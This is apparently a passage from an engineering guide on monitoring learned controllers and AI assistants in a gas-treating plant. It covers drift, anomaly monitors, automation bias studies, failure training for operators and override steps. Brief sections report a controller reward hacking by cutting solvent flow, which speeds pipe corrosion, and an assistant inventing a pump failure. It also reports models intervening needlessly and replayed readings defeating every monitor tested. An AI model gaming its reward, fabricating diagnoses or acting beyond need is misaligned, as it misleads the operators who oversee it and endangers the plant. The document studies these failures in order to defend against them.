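Drift usually develops more slowly, for example as the solvent degrades. The operator may notice that the gas settles at 2.4 ppm instead of 2, or that the controller uses more steam than it did last month. A faulty analyser or a hidden plant fault, such as the fouled exchanger, can produce the same signs. If the pipeline analyser and laboratory results both differ from the outlet analyser's reading, the outlet analyser is probably faulty. If all three match, the operator can run a trial on conventional control. If the unit still needs the extra steam, the plant has changed; otherwise, the learned controller has probably drifted.

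Oscillation often comes from delay. In the 30 minutes before the gas responds to a steam change, the controller makes six more moves. A controller that doesn't allow for the delay will keep adding steam until the first addition takes effect, and then cut too far. The steam swings up and down, and the gas follows half an hour later. A sticking valve or a fluctuating feed can produce similar swings. Where the procedure permits, the operator can hold both setpoints constant for a cycle or two. If the swings die away, the controller was causing them. Otherwise, the cause is in the valve, the PID loop or the feed.

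A setpoint at its limit may be harmless. When feed is light and the gas is clean, steam at its lower limit of 9 t/h is simply the cheapest setting. Steam at its upper limit of 14 t/h with the gas reading rising means that the controller needs more steam but can't raise the setpoint any further. A lost link can also hold the setpoint flat, so the operator should check the heartbeat signal first.

The remedy may then be to adjust something the controller doesn't. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. In one scenario, the main nitrogen supply that maintains the pressure in a methanol tank failed. Participants had to switch to a slow-starting backup and meanwhile protect the tank by regulating the pump that drew methanol from it.

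The hardest of these failures to see is one in which the controller does exactly what its reward specifies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, which often means optimising the objective as written. The gas-treating controller's reward includes steam, pumping and gas above 3 ppm, but not corrosion. The controller might therefore settle on a low solvent flow, in which each litre carries more hydrogen sulphide and attacks the pipes faster. The operator would see excellent energy figures and could easily mistake them for a real improvement.

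Only measurements outside the reward, such as corrosion probes and laboratory tests of the solvent, can expose this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging such measurements separately from the reward. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Well-known cases come mainly from robotics and simulation, so it is hard to estimate how often this happens in plants.

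### Invented statements from an assistant

A language-model assistant may attribute a problem to a pump failure that never happened. Operators can easily mistake this for a good diagnosis, because the assistant presents both in the same confident prose. They can check what it says by opening the trend, log or procedure that it cites. If it cites nothing, they should treat the statement as a guess.

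Language models can nevertheless be good at diagnosis. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) had several of them supervise the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant through a restricted set of actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, at its high reasoning setting, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. With basic control alone, 15 of those episodes ended in a trip (automatic shutdown), and the model identified the right cause in all 15.

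Across four configurations of three models, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In one, a model mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve. In another, a model began with the correct diagnosis and then switched to a loss of feed that had not occurred, which an operator could have checked against the feed flow. In the third, a model intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. The models acted needlessly in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, though only this one led to a trip. Software checked each proposed action, but in two of the trips the harm built up through a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. The models also had to choose from a list of twelve diagnoses, whereas an assistant that writes freely has more room to invent one.

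Operators should also not assume a value is fine just because the assistant hasn't mentioned it. In three runs of one scenario, the model received a summary that gave the product's composition and target but not the gap between them, and it left the product far off target every time. When the summary included the gap, the model corrected it in all three runs.

### Monitors that run continuously

No operator can make all these comparisons every five minutes, so engineers automate some of them. One method is a control chart on prediction error. A model predicts a reading from other measurements, and at each check the monitor calculates

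*z* = (*y* − *ŷ*) / σ

where *y* is the reading, *ŷ* the prediction and σ the usual size of the error. If the model predicts 2.1 ppm, the analyser reads 2.5 and σ is 0.1, then *z* is 4. Many charts raise an alarm when *z* goes beyond 3 in either direction.

That rule is poor at catching small errors that persist, as in drift. A cumulative chart adds them up. For errors in the upward direction, it calculates

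*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches, say, 5. If *z* stays at 1, *S* grows by 0.5 at each check and triggers the alarm after ten checks, or 50 minutes. The prediction must not depend on the analyser's own recent readings, however. Otherwise a frozen analyser will match its prediction perfectly.

The usual limit of 3 assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but in plant data they often don't. Conformal methods instead compare each error with a record of past errors. If 9 of 999 errors from normal running were at least as large as the present one, the score is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate score that people can also read directly as a false-alarm rate. In *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring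 with Conformal Prediction*, Burger (2025) proposes charts that also display the uncertainty, so a sudden spike in it can serve as an early signal.

Out-of-distribution scores measure how unusual the current conditions are compared with the training data. A simple one is the Mahalanobis distance *D*, given by

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where *x* is the list of current readings, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ a table of how they vary together. The score can pick out a strange combination of ordinary values. For example, a high feed flow and a low solvent flow may each be within range even though the two never occurred together in training.

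Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested several anomaly scores on a learned controller for a simulated electricity network. With each score's threshold set to catch 95% of the unusual days, the Mahalanobis distance gave false alarms on 8.4% of normal days. Zhang's own score, which measures how much several estimates of the controller's future reward disagree, gave false alarms on about 6% to 8% of normal days, and the best of the other simple scores did so on 5.9%.

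The scores differed much more in how well they reflected harm. Zhang's score tended to rise with the reward the controller lost, with a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The distance and density scores showed no clear relation to lost reward. A high distance score is therefore a reason for the operator to check the envelope, but it is a poor guide to urgency. Zhang's system automatically switches to a conventional optimiser when its score crosses a threshold.

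A simple reference model is the easiest monitor to understand. In fallback, the gas-treating unit uses 12.5 t/h of steam for 110 m³/h of solvent, or 0.114 tonnes per cubic metre. If the learned controller is running 105 m³/h of solvent on 9.5 t/h of steam, it is using 20% less than the 11.9 t/h the fallback ratio would give, and the operator should find out why. The controller may have found a real saving, or the analyser may have frozen. More detailed models can also miss problems. The simulation that checked actions in Alhazmi's study had no information about the true disturbance, so it could pass as safe an action that later contributed to a trip.

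### Tests on process data

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 monitors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely inserted artificial disturbances into normal recordings and fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. For a monitor that decides every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best statistical method and the best neural network flagged at the 0.1% rate.

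| Disturbance | Real plant: statistical | Real plant: neural | Simulator: statistical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

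Simulator results were a poor guide to the real plant, especially for the neural networks and for oscillating flow. Replay defeated every kind of monitor on both the simulator and the plant, so the active check with the field gauge matters. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a disturbance went unnoticed, since one flagged reading may be enough to alert an operator. However, the table picks the best method for each disturbance after the results were known, and Blakely set the thresholds using the monitors' training data. A site that has to choose one monitor beforehand should expect worse results.

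What a monitor can miss depends on what it measures. One of the 11 monitors measured how quickly readings change, and it scored sensors stuck at an abnormal value as less suspicious than healthy ones because a stuck reading doesn't change. A method that compares levels separated the stuck sensors from the healthy ones perfectly. An ordinary limit alarm gave no false alarms but caught very little until the disturbances became extreme. It is therefore probably better to buy two monitors that measure different things than two similar ones with higher scores.

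Hartung and colleagues compared 30 methods on the Tennessee Eastman process and on data from a pilot distillation plant, where the faults included clogging, overheating and broken instruments. They used the F1 score,

F1 = 2·*P*·*R* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of alarms that are real and *R* the share of faults that the method catches, both adjusted for how long each fault lasts. The average score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant, and no method averaged above 0.72 on any of the three pilot-plant datasets. Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to faults that grow gradually, controllers that mask them, and sensors 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones.

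On the pilot plant, the best neural networks beat the best simple methods, the reverse of Blakely's result. The two studies used different faults and scored the monitors differently, so neither shows which type a given unit needs. Both suggest that a buyer should ask for a test on the unit's own data, at a stated false-alarm rate. A high score on the standard simulator is weak evidence, because even an untrained neural network has scored above 0.93 on it, according to work cited by Hartung and colleagues.

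### Why most alerts can be false

Like the advisory aid's warnings of upsets, a monitor's alerts can be mostly false because real events are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the gas-treating controller every five minutes, which makes 8,640 checks in 30 days, and the controller is behaving abnormally at 10 of them. The monitor detects 90% of the abnormal cases and gives a false alarm at 1% of the normal ones:

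true alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 8,630 ≈ 86

Fewer than one alert in ten is real. A second check can help if it is conditionally independent of the first, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other no more likely, whether the controller is behaving normally or abnormally. Suppose the second check detects 80% of abnormal cases and gives false alarms in 5% of normal ones.

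| Rule | Abnormal cases found | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1 | 86 | 9% |
| Alert only if both agree | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 63% |
| Alert if either does | 9.8 | 0.2 | 513 | 2% |

Requiring agreement removes about 82 false alerts a month, but it also adds 1.8 missed abnormal cases a month, or about 22 a year. That is one extra miss for every 46 false alerts avoided. If each false alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the site saves less than eight hours of work per extra miss. This may be worthwhile when abnormal behaviour only wastes steam, but it is not worthwhile when abnormal behaviour could release hydrogen sulphide.

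The site can avoid most of this loss by using the second check to rank alerts instead of deleting them. The operator responds at once when both checks flag a problem, and looks into the remaining alerts during the next scan. The 1.8 cases are then reviewed late instead of being missed. Real abnormal behaviour also tends to last for several checks, so there is usually more than one chance to detect it.

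This depends on the second check being independent of the first monitor. Suppose a noisy outlet analyser causes half of the first monitor's false alerts. If the second check reads the same analyser and confirms all of those alerts, about 45 false alerts would remain instead of 4. The analyser on the export pipeline is a better choice, but it would share an error with the outlet analyser if technicians calibrated both from the same faulty gas cylinder.

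### A scan for the console

Monitors miss some abnormal behaviour, so the operator also needs a routine check. The process summaries in Alhazmi's study are a useful template. They listed the time left before each limit, trends, valves at their limits, and contradictory readings. The scan below adds the checks needed for a learned controller. It should take only a few minutes, because people tend to skip long checks when they are busy. The operator could run it at the start of the shift, hourly after that, and whenever the feed or equipment changes.

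1. Read the controller's mode and heartbeat on the live screen.
2. Estimate the time to the nearest limit by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change. Gas at 2.6 ppm that is rising by 0.2 ppm an hour will reach the 3 ppm alarm in two hours.
3. Look at the steam and solvent flows. Is either at its limit, or far from its value on a day with similar feed?
4. Look back over eight hours of trends for lines that are perfectly flat or that swing regularly.
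5. Compare the feed flow, its hydrogen sulphide content and the latest solvent strength with the operating envelope.
6. Compare the outlet analyser with the pipeline analyser. Once a shift, compare both with a laboratory sample and read the corrosion probes.
7. Open the trend or record behind any statement from the assistant before acting on it.

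## Why operators accept wrong AI output, and what failure training changes

The scan protects the unit only if the operator does it and notices what it shows. After the controller has worked well for months, one operator may skip the pipeline analyser because its readings have always matched the outlet analyser's, while another may look at it every hour and still not notice that today it reads 3.4 ppm. Researchers have seen both lapses in simulated control rooms, and some have tested whether practising with a failing system makes people better at catching its failures.

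### Omission and commission errors

Operators make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. Suppose an advisory aid monitors the gas-treating unit for upsets. The feed turns sourer, the aid gives no warning, and the operator doesn't look at the feed until the 3 ppm alarm sounds. Operators make a commission error when they follow wrong automated advice. For example, steam use is rising and the aid diagnoses a fouled heat exchanger. The operator books a crew to clean it, although the latest laboratory results show that the solvent has degraded.

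A learned controller acts without operator approval. When it cuts steam because the outlet analyser has frozen, the operator makes a mistake just by leaving the controller on. This resembles an omission error, since nothing prompts the operator to make a decision.

### Why people stop checking

A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Tasks often compete this way in a control room. For example, a maintenance crew might need a permit and an alarm might sound on another column while the automated controller holds the gas at 2 ppm without help. Checking the controller is the easiest of the three jobs to postpone. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove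 it.

When a system has been reliable for a long time, checking it feels pointless. If an hourly scan takes four minutes and would reveal a controller fault once in 2,000 hours of running, operators spend 2,000 × 4 minutes, or about 133 hours, scanning for each fault they find. Almost every scan finds nothing wrong, and an operator who skips one usually suffers no consequence. The scans are still worth the time if the fault could release hydrogen sulphide, but the individual operator rarely sees that benefit.

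Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe two opposing feedback loops that affect how much people check a system's output. Each correct answer raises trust, so people check a little less, and if nothing bad follows, checking less becomes a habit. A failure lowers trust and makes people check more. The more reliable the system is, the less often a failure interrupts the decline in checking.

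People can also read too much into a run of successes. If an aid is right with probability *p* each time, and its errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is *p*²⁰. An aid that is wrong one time in seven (*p* ≈ 0.86) therefore has about a 5% chance of such a run. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, an operator would need to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row, all under conditions like those the aid will face next.

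### A wrong aid does more damage than a missing one

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two ways an aid can fail. Their participants ran a simulated environmental control process. Most had an aid that helped them diagnose faults, while a control group had none. After several trials in which the aid was always right, it disappeared without warning for one group and gave wrong advice to another.

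When the diagnostic aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. When it disappeared, they took longer and their accuracy fell modestly. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell much more. A plausible reason is that people can see they still need to diagnose the fault when the aid gives no answer, but may think the work is done when it gives a wrong one. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when confidence in its advice is lower. This helps only if the displayed confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong.

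Professionals also follow wrong automated advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots who met icing in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots responded correctly more often with either aid when its information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice didn't fit. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended actions.

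Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. If the comparison holds, operators should have the most trouble when the systems that do the most for them fail, and a site that moves from advice to direct control should expect better routine performance but worse failures. The evidence is disputed. Researchers tested for the effect with professionally qualified operators in realistic simulators and reported only weak support for it, but critics replied that the study had too little statistical power and had measurement problems.

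### Faster reactions with weaker awareness

An AI aid can also change how well people follow what the plant is doing when the aid's advice is sound. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested 48 volunteers, mostly students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant, 25 with an AI aid and 23 without. The aid used a probabilistic model of the process to look ten minutes ahead and choose the actions with the best expected outcome. For a setpoint, it first chose a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. A reinforcement learning agent then proposed an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the aid showed only the range.

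Participants faced three faults. The table gives the average time until they took the first step, such as switching a valve to manual, and until they made the main adjustment.

| Fault | First step: no AI | First step: with AI | Main adjustment: no AI | Main adjustment: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
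| Temperature control fails | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The AI group was faster in every case, but its lead in the first step was statistically significant only for the two nitrogen faults, and its lead in the main adjustment only for the second of them. The aid recommended switching to manual, so part of the gain reflects how promptly people followed that recommendation.

Situation awareness means knowing the plant's present state, what that state means and how it is likely to change. The researchers measured it during each scenario by asking three questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The AI group scored lower. Participants also rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each scenario, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. People in the AI group therefore seem not to have noticed that they were less aware, which is a good reason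 for instructors not to rely on asking trainees whether they understood.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the AI group relied on the aid too heavily. A simpler explanation for some of the difference may be that people who spend longer working through a procedure have more time to learn what the plant is doing. No one in the experiment received wrong advice, so the results don't show whether the lower scores would have led people to accept it.

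People's opinions of an aid can also differ from how much it helps them. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers use paper procedures, on-screen procedures or AI support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. A group with paper procedures and prioritised alarms gave its procedures a slightly higher rating than any other group did, including the one with AI support.

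### The Berlin experiments: missed alarms

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested failure training in a series of experiments. The participants, all engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other values within range by itself, but occasionally a valve blocked or a sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and, in most versions, listed the actions to take. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could never give the aid their full attention.

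The screen hid each reading until a student clicked on it, and then showed it for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record exactly what each student had looked at and calculate

*v* = relevant readings opened ÷ readings needed to check the diagnosis

A student with *v* = 1 had opened everything necessary, and one with *v* = 0 had accepted the diagnosis blindly.

One of these experiments, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), used 24 students, one of whom was excluded for not following the instructions. They all spent a day learning to find and manage faults without the aid. The next day they learned to use it, and the experimenters warned them that it could fail and told them to check it. Throughout this training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of the ten faults for the others. The students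 wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

The test took place the same day, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. The practised group had also been checking more while no alarm was sounding, clicking on readings an average of 19 times per minute against 14 for the warned group.

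At the next missed fault, the thirteenth, the gap had almost closed, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group failing to respond. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the practised group had learned in training, but in a plant that first failure could cause an accident.

The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, and 74% of the students followed its diagnosis. Those who had practised with faults that the aid missed did no better than the rest. By then everyone had worked through two missed faults during the test, so they all had reason to know that the aid was fallible, but most still trusted its diagnoses. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings during the nine faults that the aid handled well, while those who caught the error had opened 89%.

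Failure training therefore seems to work one function at a time. Bahner and colleagues point to an earlier Berlin experiment that found the reverse pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't check more while the aid was silent. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but the results of the two experiments agree. It is reasonable for people to trust some functions more than others, but they risk treating a function as proven merely because they haven't yet seen it fail.

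Another experiment left a week between training and test, which is closer to working life. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automated aid. For some the aid was fully reliable, for others it sometimes missed faults, and for the rest it sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, everyone faced both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis caused far more errors than the missed fault, and people whose training had included only missed faults were very prone to accept it. They may have learned that the aid could miss faults but that any diagnosis it gave was trustworthy.

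### Looking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues found that making people check every diagnosis isn't enough to stop them accepting wrong ones. In their first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of a diagnostic aid and 14 worked with none. The simplest version gave only a diagnosis, the middle one added a list of actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

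The students with an aid had been careful, opening on average about 94% of the readings they needed. Eighteen of the 42 still accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. According to the logs, students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went at their normal speed, as though the readings agreed with the aid.

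Acceptance of the wrong diagnosis did not increase with the amount of automation. The rates were 43%, 50% and 36%, with the lowest in the most automated version. But when students had to change something in the system to tell two faults apart, those with the most automated version tended to just read the displays. An operator who should nudge the solvent setpoint to test for replayed readings may be tempted to do the same.

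These results are no argument for removing the aid. With it, students diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, while students without one managed about 91%. If the aid is right in a fraction *r* of cases, and 57% of people catch it when it is wrong, then

overall accuracy ≈ 1.00·*r* + 0.57·(1 − *r*)

This exceeds 0.91 once *r* is above about 0.79. An aid that is right 95% of the time would raise overall accuracy to about 98%. But nearly all the remaining errors would occur when the aid is wrong, and staff at a site that reports only average accuracy will not see them. The 57% comes from people encountering their first wrong diagnosis, so it could change with experience.

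Reichenbach and colleagues then examined how an earlier failure changes what people do. They had 88 students use the most automated version of the aid. (Manzey and colleagues later published the same experiment in more detail.) Everyone first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. All the students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many accepted that final diagnosis.

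| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure was associated with a much lower error rate. The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common, although the researchers had expected it to. But even the long session lasted only about two hours, so it provides little evidence of how a year of reliable service affects an operator.

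Among students in the longer sessions, an early failure also caused a sharp fall in trust, which recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but their checking hardly changed. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and the difference lasted for the whole session. An instructor therefore need not conclude that the lesson has worn off when a trainee's trust returns to normal.

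The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. The last student had opened every reading and reported them correctly, but followed the aid anyway without giving a clear reason. Only 4 of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

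Recall alone doesn't prove that attention made the difference, because people remember a surprising reading more easily than an expected one. Still, the students who reported a normal nitrogen flow had just had a low reading on their screens. For an operator, then, a tick beside "outlet and pipeline analysers compared" is weak evidence that the two readings agreed.

### How much training can prevent

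Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support their conclusion about instructions. All the students in those experiments were told that the aid could fail and should be checked, but 80% of those given only a warning still missed the first silent fault.

The conclusion about training is right only in a strict sense. Two of the 44 students with an earlier failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did most of the students who had practised only with missed alarms, but training that includes the right kind of failure seems to make a large difference. Manzey is an author of both the review and these experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues recommended considering experience of failures when designing operator training. Training can reduce the bias, but it shouldn't be a plant's only protection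 against it.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. With 44 people in each group, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 15% with an earlier failure, and from about 11% to 35% without one. One more error among the students with an earlier failure would have left the difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The missed-alarm result rests on even fewer people, and each student in the practised group accounts for about nine percentage points. Error rates for accepting a first wrong diagnosis also ranged from about 20% to 74% in the Berlin experiments, so none of these figures is a forecast for a particular control room.

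The short delay between training and test is a bigger problem for a plant that trains its operators once a year. The Berlin students were tested within hours of encountering the failures. The longest gap in the experiments described here was one week, and by the end of that test the training groups no longer differed in trust. Operators may also lose diagnostic and manual skill over months, which would leave them unable to act even if they suspected the AI was wrong.

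Experienced operators might do better or worse than the students. They know their plant far more thoroughly, so they may be more likely to notice a contradictory reading. But they have also watched the system succeed for months rather than hours, which may make them trust it more. Wrong advice misled the pilots in the icing experiment even though they had experience and physical cues to help them.

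Modern AI may make errors harder to catch. In the Berlin simulation, the readings unmistakably contradicted a wrong diagnosis. A language-model assistant can give a partly correct diagnosis and explain the wrong part fluently. Such systems also fail where people don't expect it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as jagged, because leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An operator who has seen an assistant diagnose a complicated upset may not think to check whether it has read the valve position correctly.

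Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator doesn't automatically solve the problem. If two people each miss a wrong diagnosis 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the first tells the second the aid's diagnosis and asks for confirmation, the second is likely to make the same mistake, and the chance that both miss it rises towards 20%. It is probably better for the second person to form an opinion from the readings before hearing the diagnosis.

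### Distrust of a sound system

Operators can also trust a system too little. A presentation for the US National Academies describes people ignoring an aid or turning it off, and links this to the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to disregard true ones. The advisory aid whose warnings were real only 31% of the time could easily have this effect. Swissgrid's operators hardly used their energy-buying tool while it only gave advice, partly because they were sceptical of it.

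Distrust does harm even when it doesn't lead to an incident. If the gas-treating controller would have used 11 t/h of steam and a suspicious operator runs the unit on fallback at 12.5 t/h for a 12-hour shift, the site uses an extra 18 tonnes of steam. More seriously, an operator who has learned to dismiss an aid's warnings will dismiss the correct ones too.

Bahner and colleagues use a distinction between compliance, which means acting when a system gives a warning, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance, though researchers disagree about how separate the two effects are. Either way, an instructor who includes many false alarms in training should watch whether trainees become slower to respond to real alarms.

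A questionnaire about trust is a poor way to detect either problem. The National Academies presentation notes that people's trust in a system correlates positively, but often weakly, with how much they depend on it. A site can learn more by recording which readings operators open before they accept a recommendation, and how often they override a controller that turns out to have been right.

### Which functions should fail in training

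A seeded failure is a known AI fault that an instructor places in a simulation or test. Practice with one kind of failure protected students mainly against that kind, so each AI function that operators depend on should fail at least once during training. The table lists suitable failures for the gas-treating unit.

| Function | Seeded failure | Likely error | Evidence available to the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
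| Warning of upsets | No warning when the feed turns sourer | Omission | Feed analyser, rising gas trend |
| Diagnosis | Blames a fouled exchanger when the solvent has degraded | Commission | Normal solvent temperature, laboratory result |
| Recommended setting | Proposes less steam while the gas is already rising | Commission | Gas trend, pipeline analyser |
| Direct control | Cuts steam on a frozen analyser reading | Omission | Flat line, pipeline analyser |
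| Written summary | Omits that steam has reached its upper limit | Omission | Steam setpoint and its limit |

The simulator has to include the evidence in the last column. If the exercise contains nothing that contradicts the AI, trainees can catch the failure only by guessing, and they will learn to distrust the system without learning how to check it. At least one failure should involve a task that looks easy, because operators are least likely to check those tasks. Another should require an active test, such as a small setpoint change, because people with highly automated aids tended to skip such tests.

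Trainers should spend more of the available time on wrong output than on missing output, because wrong output reduced accuracy more in Wickens and colleagues' experiment and led to more errors in the experiment with the one-week gap. The known failures on the console card are a good first source of scenarios, but some scenarios should use failures that are not on the card, or trainees will learn to recognise only the listed ones.

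### How often they should fail

In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, one wrong diagnosis changed the students' behaviour for the rest of the session, and two missed faults had a similar effect in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. A reasonable minimum is therefore for operators to experience one or two failures of each function in training before they first work with a system. If a software update introduces a new weakness, operators should experience it in the simulator before they encounter it on shift.

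The AI should fail in only a minority of the exercises. If it is wrong half the time, a trainee can do well by overriding it constantly, which would be a bad habit in the plant. Bahner and colleagues used two failures in ten faults. At that rate, covering two failures of each of the five functions in the table would take 50 exercises, with the AI working properly in 40 of them. The Berlin students met about ten faults an hour, so 50 would take five hours. The gas-treating unit takes 30 minutes to respond to a steam change, so for most exercises instructors would have to speed up the simulator or use short recorded episodes.

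The timing of failures also needs to be unpredictable. If every session contains exactly one failure, trainees can relax once they have found it. Giving each exercise an independent 20% chance of failure avoids this. A session of ten exercises then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no failures, so trainees will sometimes complete a whole session in which they should leave the AI alone. Instructors should explain that failures are far more common in the simulator than in the plant, so that trainees don't expect a 20% failure rate at work.

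### What feedback trainees need

A failure that the trainee never notices has the opposite of the intended effect, because it feels like one more success. The students in Bahner and colleagues' training wrote down each fault as they noticed it, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their detection within 20 minutes. Instructors can easily do the same. After each block, they should go through every seeded failure, show when the first sign appeared on the screen and compare it with the trainee's notes.

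To find out whether a trainee looked at a reading without noticing it, the instructor can freeze the exercise just after the decision, blank the screen and ask what the important readings were. The answer and a record of which displays the trainee opened help to identify what went wrong. A trainee who never opened the pipeline analyser needs practice with the scan. One who opened it but remembers 2 ppm when it read 3.4 needs practice in reading it attentively. One who remembers the 3.4 but followed the AI may need a firm rule, such as never acting on a diagnosis while an independent check contradicts it.

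Trainees can read process data more attentively by saying what they expect before they look. If the AI blames a fouled exchanger, the trainee might say, "The solvent should be reaching the regenerator colder than usual," and only then open the temperature reading. A normal temperature then contradicts the trainee's prediction, which makes it harder to overlook. The Berlin experiments did not test this technique, so a site that adopts it should compare results before and after.

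Instructors should also discuss exercises in which the AI was right. If the controller raises steam sharply because the feed has turned sourer, and the trainee switches the controller off, the instructor should show the feed reading that explained the increase and ask which observation would have justified an override. Some of these exercises should closely resemble a seeded failure. For example, steam falls in the seeded failure because an analyser has frozen. In the matching exercise, it falls by the same amount because the feed has become cleaner, and both gas analysers confirm that the treated gas is still at 2 ppm. A trainee who overrides in both cases has learned to distrust falling steam and still needs to learn to compare the analysers.

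## Overriding a learned controller safely, step by step

If the outlet and pipeline analysers disagree while the learned controller keeps cutting steam, the operator has good reason to switch the controller off. Switching it off is quick, but it can leave the steam at its last bad setting or leave a second controller counteracting the operator's changes. The table gives a safer order of steps for the gas-treating unit.

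| Step | What the operator does | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stabilise | Holds or reduces the feed, postpones calibrations and equipment changes | The operator adjusts a setting that a learned controller still controls | The setting reverts within minutes |
| 2. Choose an override | Picks the mildest one that stops the harm | The controller can do the same harm through its other setpoint | Steam holds steady but solvent flow falls |
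| 3. Confirm | Checks that both loops now take their setpoints from the operator | The command did not reach one loop | That loop's setpoint still moves every five minutes |
| 4. Run on the fallback | Enters the setpoints on the console card and leaves them there | The operator keeps the controller's last setpoints, or tries to fine-tune | Steam is below 12.5 t/h, or the gas swings half an hour after each adjustment |
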